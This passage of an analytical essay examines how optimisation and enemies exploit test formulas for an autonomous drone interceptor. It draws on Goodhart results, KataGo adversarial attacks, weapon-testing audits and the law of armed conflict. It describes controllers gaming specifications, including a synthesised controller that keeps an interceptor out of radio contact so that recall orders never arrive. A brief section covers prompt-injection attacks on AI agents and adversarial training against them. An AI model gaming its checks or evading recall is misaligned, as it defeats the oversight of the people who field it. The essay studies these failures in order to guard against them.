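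Selection can exert more pressure because nobody has to understand why a build scores well. Suppose a contractor makes 20 builds of the interceptor, runs each against the formula and delivers the one with the highest score. Each build's score has two parts:

score = true quality + formula error

The error is whatever the formula wrongly adds or takes away. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

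The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the best score averages 1.41 × 1.87 = 2.64. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the best score on average, or 1.32. With only one build, there is no selection and the expected error is zero.

Hu and Tang give a general formula for the winner's expected error:

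expected error = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average size of the largest of that many standard normal draws. For the 20 builds, this gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.87 = 1.32. Other numbers of builds give:

| Builds compared | Average best score | Part that is true quality | Part that is error |
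|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Picking the top build is still sensible, since it is 1.32 better than a typical one, but its score overstates its quality. If the military requires a true quality of 2, a build that scores 2.64 appears to pass easily but on average falls well short. The expected error grows slowly with the number of builds, and going from 20 to 1,000 adds less than 1 to it. Selection is also limited to builds that somebody has made.

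These figures assume normally distributed errors, so very large errors are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally huge, behave differently. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about keeping only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining candidates eventually falls back to that of an unselected candidate. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

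El-Mhamdi and Hoang (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the error is the difference between the measure and the goal.

Testing more builds can lead a contractor to deliver a worse weapon. As a crude example, suppose error adds an extra 10 points to the score of one build in 100, because that build happens to fire mostly over a blank part of the map. Such a build wins almost every time it is among the candidates, though its true quality is only average. A set of 20 builds usually won't include one, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.1. With 200 builds, one is usually present, and that average drops to about 0.6 while the winning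 score rises from about 4 to nearly 10.

The interceptor's formula offers some protection because no run in which the drone fires can score above 1. The confidence margin can't exceed (1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 1, and robustness is the smaller margin. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. But a run in which the drone never fires still scores infinity unless the engineers treat it separately.

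Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. They aren't independent in the interceptor example, because a build that fires over unmapped ground also hits more often.

### Training on the failures

A team with a learned controller can use a falsification program to choose its training cases. The learning algorithm then does the optimising, and it can reach any behaviour that the controller's network can represent and the simulator can score.

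Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on two simulated driving systems, a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control. Their formula required that the car never hit the car in front and never drive backwards. They first trained each controller for 200,000 steps without an adversary. Then, after every ten rounds of training, a falsification program searched for movements of the car in front that would make the controller violate the formula. Each search produced ten such movements for the controller to train on.

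They then tested the controllers on 28,037 scenarios that used the recorded movements of cars on German highways. After ordinary training, the braking assistant crashed in 4.59 percent of them. Training against a second learning program, which tried to lower the controller's reward, cut the crash rate to 2.70 percent, and training on the falsification results cut it to 0.015 percent, about 1/300 of the rate after ordinary training. For the cruise control, the crash rates after the three kinds of training were 0.24 percent, 0.17 percent and zero, in the same order.

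So using a test formula in training can work very well. It helped that this formula covers a narrow property almost completely, and that the final test used traffic the controllers hadn't trained on. The braking assistant's reward was −1 for violating the formula and 0 otherwise, so the reward and the test formula were effectively the same. A car that stopped and never moved again would have scored perfectly on both. The cruise control's reward also included a penalty for driving slower than the car in front.

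Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) had a more mixed result in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. They trained a simulated vessel to reach a destination while giving way to another vessel under the international collision rules, which they wrote in signal temporal logic. Every version of the controller lost reward for breaking the rules, and some also practised on encounters that a falsification program had chosen because the current controller broke the rules in them.

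In ordinary random encounters where the rules applied, these versions complied about 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the version without falsification. But they reached the destination in only 44 to 47 percent of runs, compared with 75 percent. All the versions had the same reward, so changing the practice encounters was enough to change what the vessel did. Müller and colleagues had tuned the learning settings for the version without falsification, which may explain part of the drop in arrivals. When runs in which no rule applied are included, every version complied about 96 percent of the time, so the overall compliance rate doesn't show these differences.

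The vessel followed the rules more often when they mattered, so it wasn't gaming its formula. But the formula that guided the falsification program didn't include reaching the destination, and the vessel got worse at reaching it. An interceptor trained this way might fire fewer bad shots but also stop fewer intruders.

The method also would not help the family in the unmapped house. The controller is trained to avoid mapped buildings, which it can do by firing elsewhere, including at the unmapped house.

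### Generating the controller from the formula

The formula shapes the system most in reactive synthesis, where a program takes the formula and a model of the environment and constructs a controller that provably satisfies the formula, if one exists. The formula usually requires the controller to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. The program searches over every strategy the model allows, and no engineer reviews the candidates during the search.

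In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) show how this goes wrong in a maze of 3 by 2 cells. (GR(1) is a class of temporal-logic formulas for which synthesis is relatively fast.) Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the middle column is the only way between the two rows. One robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. A second robot shares the maze, and neither can enter an occupied cell.

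If the second robot parked in the middle, the first could never do its job. The specification therefore assumes that the second robot will keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners, which forces it to leave the middle from time to time. A sensible strategy for the first robot is to wait until the way is free and then cross.

Slugs, a synthesis tool, produced a different strategy. Once the second robot has reached the top row, the first robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption about it is false and the if–then formula is automatically true. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first robot stops in the middle column and traps it. Either way, the first robot never reaches the upper left corner, yet the proof that it meets its specification is valid.

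Majumdar and colleagues tried five sizes of maze, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. Blocking was also simpler, taking 10 internal states in the smallest maze, compared with 46 for a strategy that let both robots work. When they let the second robot move two cells at a time and jump over the first, blocking became impossible, and the same algorithm returned strategies that performed the intended task. As with the racing boat in the lagoon, the loophole depended on the surroundings as well as on the formula.

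The search for a strategy that made the formula true involved no learning, reward, training data or neural network. Specification gaming can therefore occur in a weapon whose controller never learned anything, if something optimised the weapon's behaviour against the formula.

Learned controllers can also satisfy a formula in this empty way. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, describes a grid in which an agent that enters one marked square must later visit another, the reset square. One path to the goal visits both squares and another avoids both. The paths are equally long, earn the same reward and both satisfy the formula. Bacchiani checks whether a path would still satisfy the formula if the reset square were out of reach. If it would, the reset requirement never applied to that path.

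To prevent this, Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. At every point in a run, it must still be possible for the second robot to visit its corners. The blocking robot breaks this rule as soon as it settles in the corner for good. Because the rule concerns what could still happen, engineers can't tell from a recording of a single run whether a controller obeys it, and they can't add it to the formula as another clause. Majumdar and colleagues instead built it into the search algorithm, which made the search about ten times slower in their first set of mazes.

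The remedy is limited even among friendly robots, because it assumes the second robot can use whatever route remains open. If the second robot had to return to the lower left to recharge before heading for the upper right, the new strategy could still block it.

This remedy works badly when the environment is an enemy. Suppose the interceptor's specification assumes that hostile drones keep entering a northern corridor, and guarantees that the interceptor stops each one there. Under the remedy, the interceptor would always have to leave the enemy a way into the corridor, even though the commander would be glad to have the drones kept out altogether. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) accept that a designer may want the controller to defeat the assumptions when the environment is purely adversarial. In most other settings, they compare such a controller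 to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

But a weapon's surroundings also include people on its own side. Suppose the specification says that the interceptor will obey every recall order if its radio link keeps coming back. A synthesised controller could satisfy this by flying the interceptor behind a hill and keeping it there, so that the link never returns. The remedy is desirable here, so designers would have to apply it to assumptions about operators, friendly aircraft and civilians, but not to those about the enemy.

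*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) raises a different worry, that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, even if the assumptions describe the real surroundings poorly. Once something breaks an assumption, the controller may do anything.

### When people shape the test

Organisations can also game a test without an algorithm. In the late 1980s GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the operational tests of six major weapon systems. These tests are meant to show how a weapon performs in realistic conditions. According to GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), the Defense Department often made significant changes to test plans after they were approved, and the changes reduced realism in a way that favoured the weapon. Contractor staff monitored tests on site. The troops knew the test range,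 so they were under less stress than they would have been in combat. According to GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting*, all six weapons had reached full production by the end of fiscal year 1987.

GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986) had already counted 32 cases in which tests did not adequately replicate operational conditions, and 25 in which the objectives, criteria and plans were incomplete, unclear or missing.

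These findings show that the changes helped the weapons, but they don't prove that anyone set out to cheat. Testers may have a good reason to make a test easier. Before a 1984 trial of a missile interceptor, the Defense Department made the target more visible in infrared because it was unsure how well the sensor would perform. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* found this reasonable, but also found that the department had not told Congress.

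Manheim and Garrabrant connect human gaming with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it. They also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly invented story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to kill.

A training algorithm can change only the weapon's behaviour, not the test formula. People can also change the test plan, targets or location, which usually leaves the weapon as it was and misleads whoever decides whether to buy it. Because people know what the test is for, they can be questioned by investigators and penalised under a contract. But they exploit only the gaps they can think of, while an automated search also finds gaps that nobody knew about. A company in a hurry to pass could combine deliberate gaming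 with automated search by letting an optimiser run longer and not asking why the score went up.

### Held-back tests, new formulas and independent testers

The simplest defence is to hold back some test scenarios that the developers never see. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 questions that had played no part in selection were enough to remove the bias from the reported improvement on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Held-back tests make the measurement less biased, but they don't necessarily lead to a better product. Hu and Tang also tried choosing the best rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half, and over whole runs this did no better than keeping the top scorer. Once the team has changed the weapon in response to a held-back test, those scenarios are part of development and no longer give an unbiased measurement.

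Testing on new scenarios also doesn't correct errors in the formula. Suppose that in the example with 20 builds, half the variance of the error comes from the luck of which scenarios the contractor ran and half from gaps in the formula. Each source then contributes 0.66 to the winner's error of 1.32. If testers run the winner on fresh scenarios with the same formula, its average score drops from 2.64 to 1.98, which is still 0.66 above its true quality of 1.32.

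To find the rest of the error, testers need a formula with different gaps, which means it can't rely on the same map. A simulator contains the position of every simulated house, so testers can add houses that are missing from the drone's map and measure the distance from the debris to the houses themselves. This works as long as nobody has optimised the weapon against the new formula too. Changing the formula regularly helps for the same reason, but it makes builds from different years harder to compare.

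Someone with no stake in the result has to write these tests and keep them secret. Independent testers also need to see how the weapon makes decisions. Porter and colleagues recommend giving testers rights to the decision software and its data, because companies' proprietary claims have already kept testers from seeing how several systems work.

The testers also need enough staff. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapon tests across the US services, had large staff cuts in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. An office this short of staff and expertise may have to accept the developer's own formula.

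## Adversaries who choose the conditions of use

In the standard account of reward misspecification, the system itself finds the gap in the reward formula, as the racing boat did. With a weapon, enemies also search deliberately for cases its specification omits. They can put optimisation pressure on an interceptor even if its code never changes.

The untrained interceptor's 2 percent harm rate is based on intruders continuing to use the same routes. If the enemy sends every drone over unmapped ground, the rate rises to 10 percent without any training, which is higher than the 8.9 percent that the invented training process reached after 20 rounds. The enemy might do this because it wants the harm for propaganda, or simply because it prefers the route.

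### Average-case and worst-case failure

The operating distribution gives each situation s a share of engagements, p(s), when nobody is trying to cause it. Write f(s) for the probability that the weapon fails in that situation. Then:

average-case failure rate = the sum of p(s) × f(s) over all situations

An enemy can't change f without changing the weapon, but can replace p with another distribution, q, by choosing when, where and how to attack:

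worst-case failure rate = the highest sum of q(s) × f(s) that the enemy can bring about at an acceptable cost

Suppose a rare kind of radar clutter occurs naturally in 1 of 10,000 engagements and makes the interceptor fail half the time. Suppose also that an enemy has found out how to produce the clutter and can manage it in 30 percent of engagements. Ignoring all other causes of failure, the two rates are:

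average case: 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

worst case: 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15

The second rate is 3,000 times the first. The interceptor handles the clutter as badly as before, so the whole increase comes from encountering the clutter more often.

A team that ran 10,000 simulated engagements drawn from p would have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no failure from this cause. In 100 real engagements against this enemy, the interceptor would fail about 15 times. The team's estimate would have been accurate for p, and a larger sample would only have made it more precise.

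The average case is still the right measure for things the enemy doesn't control, such as worn bearings and most of the weather. A weapon needs both figures, and a change can improve one while worsening the other. For example, an upgrade that halves the failure rate in ordinary rain might also make the radar easier to fool.

### How capable to assume the enemy is

A worst-case analysis is of little use unless it limits what the enemy can do, because an enemy who can do anything always wins. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) gives the example of a robot that shares a workspace with a person. The robot has to avoid the person and, from time to time, spend two steps in a row at a charging station. A synthesis tool will correctly report that no controller can guarantee this, because the person could always step into the robot's lane.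 Yet an engineer could easily write a controller that works as long as the person sometimes has other things to do.

Raju and colleagues therefore limit the memory of the simple machine that models the person's behaviour. With three internal states, the person can block at most two lanes, so the robot can find a free one, but a fourth state lets the person keep the robot from charging at all. They also prove that deciding whether any controller can beat an opponent with limited memory is computationally hard in general, so exact answers are unlikely for complicated opponents.

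For a weapon, cost is a more natural limit than memory. Suppose destroying the base's fuel store is worth $10 million to the enemy, and a single drone that gets past the interceptor will destroy the store. A trick that raises the interceptor's failure rate from almost zero to 0.15 is then worth up to $1.5 million per attack. This may be far more than the drone costs, so testers who base the limit only on what a drone operator usually spends will set it too low.

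### What a search for likely failures overlooks

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. Suppose the interceptor has one failure with a likelihood of 0.001, caused by a gust of wind together with sensor noise. It has another with a likelihood of 0.000001, caused by a sequence of false radar echoes that would almost never occur by chance but that an enemy can produce cheaply. The logarithms of these likelihoods are −6.9 and −13.8, so the search program scores the gust higher and returns it instead of the failure the enemy would use.

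Koren and colleagues give a good reason for looking for the most likely failure, which is that its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. In this example the bound is 0.001. If an enemy produces the false echoes in 30 percent of engagements, the bound is too low by a factor of 300. They warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. Estimates of how likely the enemy is to choose each action would not meet this requirement for long, because those probabilities would change as soon as the enemy had studied the weapon.

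A better repair is to treat the enemy's actions differently from the weather. For gusts and sensor noise, testers can keep the log-probability reward that Lee and colleagues use, and they can charge the enemy's actions at what those actions would cost the enemy:

reward at each step = log p(natural disturbance) − λ × cost(enemy action)

The constant λ converts money, or whatever else the enemy must give up, into the same units as the logarithm. Like the probability term, the cost term makes the search less likely to return failures that no weapon could prevent.

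Someone has to supply the costs, however, and enemies hide what their equipment can do. Testers depend on intelligence from captured hardware, intercepted signals and observed exercises, some of it years old. Here is how an error would affect the ranking, with invented figures:

| Failure | Likelihood without an enemy | Enemy's cost as estimated | Enemy's actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust and sensor noise | 0.001 | Enemy can't cause it | Enemy can't cause it |
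| Loss of satellite navigation | 0.00001 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| False radar echoes | 0.000001 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The false echoes rank last by likelihood but first by estimated cost. But the cost estimate for satellite navigation is a hundred times too high. If the testers assume that the enemy will spend at most $1.5 million, they will leave that failure out, although the enemy can easily afford it. They could guard against this by using the lowest plausible cost for each action. The search would then return more failures, including some that no real enemy can cause, and someone would have to sort through them.

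### Decoys, interference and protected status

This kind of deception long predates autonomous weapons. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of foil strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Serbian forces set out dummy tanks, and NATO aircraft struck some of them. A decoy exploits the difference between what a sensor measures and what its user wants to know. If it looks hostile enough, it can raise the classifier's confidence above 0.9, and the interceptor then uses its shot on it without violating the formula.

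Electronic interference corrupts the measurements themselves. In Ukraine, Russian jamming of satellite navigation has made some guided shells and bombs much less accurate. If the interceptor misjudges its own position, its value for d is also wrong. It might calculate that the debris will land 62 metres from the nearest mapped building when the true distance is 10 metres.

Some deceptions exploit rules that protect people. In 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers freed 15 hostages from the guerrilla group FARC. One wore the Red Cross emblem, and Colombia's president later apologised for it. The law of armed conflict permits camouflage and decoys, but it forbids misuse of the emblem and bars fighters from pretending to be civilians in order to kill.

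Engineers can't fix this problem just by adding the missing rule to the formula. Without a rule about the emblem, the interceptor may shoot down a medical aircraft. But if they add a rule that it must never fire at an aircraft showing the emblem, an enemy willing to break the law can then protect an attack drone by painting the emblem on it. The rule is still right, because medical aircraft need the protection.

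### When the enemy learns the rules

An enemy who knows the interceptor's requirement can exploit both kinds of error in it. The interceptor won't fire if it predicts debris within 50 metres of a mapped building, so the enemy can send drones in over a town, where no shot is permitted. The enemy can also draw the interceptor's fire over places where people live but the map shows no buildings. In both cases the interceptor follows the same rules as before and doesn't game its formula, but the enemy chooses situations in which those rules lead to bad results.

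A fixed rule is especially easy to exploit because it has the same effects in every copy of the weapon. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes, and that many could fail at once across a force. By contrast, a trick that fools one human crew may not fool another.

This is one reason why militaries keep some capabilities secret. Britain held back the foil strips for more than a year because it expected Germany to copy them. Germany had developed the same method and held back for the same reason. The US military uses the term "wartime reserve modes" for settings and procedures, such as those for radars, that it avoids revealing before a war. Secrecy also makes testing harder, because no simulator includes the other side's reserve modes. It also limits how many people on one's own side know the failure specification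 and can point out what it leaves out.

Secrecy also becomes less effective with use. An enemy who watches enough engagements can work out, without seeing the formula, that the interceptor holds fire near buildings.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest experiments on this kind of attack come from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

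The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it learned a different attack, in which it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

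This adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It generally plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

KataGo's developers wanted it to win games, and its training rewarded winning, so its reward was not misspecified in the usual sense. The result therefore shows that an opponent can find disastrous weaknesses even in a system whose reward leaves out nothing important. Similarly, a better failure specification for a weapon would help testers recognise failures, but it wouldn't remove the situations in which the controller performs badly.

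An enemy in war would rarely have as much chance to practise as Wang and colleagues, who could play as many games as they could pay for and lose without consequence. The enemy would need a captured interceptor or a good copy of its software to practise on. But people can learn an attack that was developed by a machine, and an attack developed against one system can work against others. One of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but both programs are superhuman, and the adversary had never played either of them.

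### The attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as starting points for some of its practice games, initially 0.08 percent of them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move.

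Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to resist. The other used a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. They trained new adversaries against each:

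| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows for the same program involve different adversaries, so they don't show the effect of search alone. KataGo's developer made this point about two of the rows in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about the research. The 91 percent result came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the other results all came from versions of the ring attack. Human players can teach a beginner to defend against the ring, yet a program far stronger than any human kept losing to new versions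 of it.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 steps won only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Even so, one of the new adversaries needed less than 5 percent of the computing that had gone into the program it beat.

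A later design does better against old attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined two types of network so that the program could take in the whole board. This cut the measured probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. But the test used existing games and no newly trained adversary. KataGo's first defence also did very well against the old attack until the adversary had more training, and none of these defences has yet held against an opponent trained to break it.

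### Hostile users of ordinary AI systems

People also attack deployed AI systems every day, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that rewords such instructions until they get past whatever defence is in place. If the defenders train their detector on the reworded instructions, the program runs again and finds others, because "the attacker always moves last". Although the boat had no enemy, many of today's AI systems do, so the contrast between weapons and reward-trained systems is partly one of degree.

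The defences that did best in *AutoDojo* limited where an agent may get the inputs for its actions, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. The interceptor could have a similar limit, such as being able to fire only within a fixed area, whatever its classifier outputs. The limit would work even against an unforeseen decoy, but an enemy who knew the area's boundary could stay just outside it.

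Weapons still differ from most other AI systems in three respects:

- **Concealed capability.** People who attack a chatbot have little reason to wait, so its developers see many of the attacks and can respond. A military may save its best method for the first day of a war.
- **Few real encounters.** A chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day will meet an attack used in one conversation per million about ten times a day. An interceptor might see 40 engagements in a year, and its operators may not be able to tell a successful deception from an ordinary miss.
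- **Lethal stakes.** A company can withdraw a bad answer or block an account. Nobody can reverse a strike on a house, so learning from the first few failures costs lives.

Each of these has exceptions. Some attackers of commercial systems also hold back their methods for later use, and an AI agent that controls industrial equipment can kill people. Weapons also have an advantage, because an enemy usually has to bring equipment within range and risk losing it, while almost anyone can attack a public chatbot from home at little cost.

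### Practising against simulated enemies

Training against a simulated enemy helps when developers can't meet the real one often enough, and builders of air-combat controllers already do it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. The researchers froze Solly at several stages of its training and trained an opponent to exploit each version. The opponent's average gain per round fell from about 1.0 against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones.

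Language models also benefit from adversarial training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model against an attacker that was learning at the same time. After training, the success rate of one automated method of provoking harmful answers fell from 45 to 7 percent, and that of another fell from 62 to 25 percent.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several training methods for a two-player game, including league training, in which a player practises against a varied pool of opponents. Players trained against opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but each still lost more than half its games to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

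Simulated enemies can also become too similar. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that self-play steadily made language models more resistant to hostile instructions, including ones held back from training, but that some ways of training the attacker made it settle on a narrow class of attacks. A defender that has faced only those attacks may look strong in the simulator because the attacker no longer produces any others.

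A simulated enemy can use only the actions its designers gave it. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) took players trained by self-play and let an adversary remove some of their available moves, much as jamming might cut a drone's radio link. The players did much worse. In one comparison, practising with moves missing at random reduced the average loss only from 2.45 to 1.82, because the adversary removed moves when they mattered most.

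The closest example to the interceptor is *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026), in which a team of simulated drones learned to catch another drone in nets while that drone learned to escape. Each side played half its practice games against the other side's latest version and half against a selection of past versions, with the hardest ones appearing most often. Training took 10 billion simulated steps and about five and a half hours on a single computer, so practice opponents were plentiful.

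The escaping drone quickly learned to fly close to the arena's walls, which its pursuers tended to avoid. To discourage this, Gavin and Bronz added a penalty that applied only to the escaping drone and confined it to the middle of the arena, about 5 percent of the total volume. This suited their purpose of studying agile flight in open space. But the escaping drone had found a real weakness in its pursuers, and a hostile drone near a base would have no such penalty to keep it from exploiting that weakness.

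Gavin and Bronz also gave both sides the same ability to manoeuvre and left out target detection. They acknowledge that these assumptions limit the results' practical relevance. Jamming and decoys mostly interfere with detection, so an interceptor trained this way would get no practice against them. Its developers could add both to the simulator, but only in forms they knew about or could imagine.

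An enemy's new method may therefore appear for the first time in combat. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defended system could keep updating while opponents try to learn how to exploit it. This carries little risk for a Go program, but every update to an interceptor produces an untested controller. The military would have to test the new controller within days, or restrict where the old one may fire until the new one is ready.

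## Legal review and human judgment alongside the formula

Officers, not a formula, would decide whether to field a retrained interceptor or restrict the old one. This bears on the fourth premise of the argument from likeness, that the formula alone decides which behaviour survives. Unlike the racing boat in training, a new weapon normally also has to satisfy lawyers, senior officials and commanders, who can reject it regardless of its score.

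The premise is therefore false for any weapon that goes through these checks. But the people doing the checks learn much of what they know about the weapon from its test results, so a gap in the formula can mislead them too.

### Legal review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, which protect people in war. Article 36 requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state.

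The duty to review a weapon begins while the weapon is still under study, and a state that buys a finished weapon abroad has to do its own review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, advises states to repeat the review after any significant modification. States usually assign the review to military lawyers with technical advisers. No outside body checks the result, and states don't have to publish it.

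More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China and Britain, although many of them have no known procedure for these reviews. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Iran are not parties either. American military lawyers review new weapons anyway, under a Pentagon policy that is older than the Protocol.

Some weapons fail the review outright, such as one that nobody can aim at a specific military target. An interceptor that shoots at drones would pass that test easily. According to the ICRC's commentary, reviewers need to consider only the weapon's normal expected use, not every possible misuse.

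Reviewers of a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier. The interceptor automates part of that choice, so its reviewers also have to ask whether a commander who switches it on can still obey the rules on attacks. They might approve it on condition that it fires only over ground surveyed within the past month. That would solve most of the problem of unmapped houses without changing the failure specification.

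### Distinction and proportionality

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The Protocol counts violence in defence as an attack, so the rule covers shooting down an incoming drone. A formula can capture part of the rule, and the interceptor's requirement that the classifier be at least 90 percent confident is an attempt to do so. But the engineers chose that figure, since the law doesn't set one.

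Proportionality is much harder to write down. The rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The interceptor's formula includes neither civilian harm nor military advantage, and its distance condition is at best a rough substitute for civilian harm.

Suppose the interceptor is about to fire with c = 0.95 and d = 62, which gives a robustness of 0.24 whatever the intruder is carrying. The debris has a 20 percent chance of killing someone in a house 62 metres away. If the intruder is carrying explosives towards a barracks where 80 soldiers are asleep, most military lawyers would call the shot lawful. If it has only a camera and is filming a car park visible in commercial satellite images, shooting it down has almost no military value, and the same risk to the house is probably excessive.

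Engineers could try to add the missing comparison:

expected civilian harm ≤ k × expected military advantage

They would then need a common unit for dead civilians and protected fuel stores, and a value for k. The law specifies neither. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign in the former Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give civilian harm and military advantage the same relative weights. The tribunal later judged such cases by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected.

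A military could still choose its own k as a matter of policy, which would improve the formula. But the military advantage of a shot depends on facts that the drone doesn't have. If a convoy is due to leave that car park in an hour, the camera drone's pictures could get people killed, and shooting it down becomes far more valuable. The camera drone, the house and the predicted debris haven't changed, and the only new fact is in the commander's plans. Proportionality is a standard that somebody applies to the facts of each case, and one shot can meet it while another with identical sensor readings does not.

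Militaries use numerical limits for civilian harm, often to determine who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for air strikes they expected to kill 30 or more civilians, but a strike expected to kill fewer could still be unlawful.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing, legal review and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials.

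The directive's definition of failure covers much more than violating a formula. A weapon fails if it cannot perform "as intended or designed", and the listed causes include decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The rules are meant to reduce unintended engagements, which include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Debris falling on an unmapped house could therefore count as a failure under the directive even though the interceptor satisfies its formula. The directive also states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so an interceptor that never fires would not meet the directive's aim despite its perfect score under the formula.

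Testing has to show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a failure rate measured under peacetime conditions isn't enough. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. Testers have to look for unanticipated behaviour, and after the weapon enters service, somebody has to keep monitoring it for changes in its surroundings that call for more tests.

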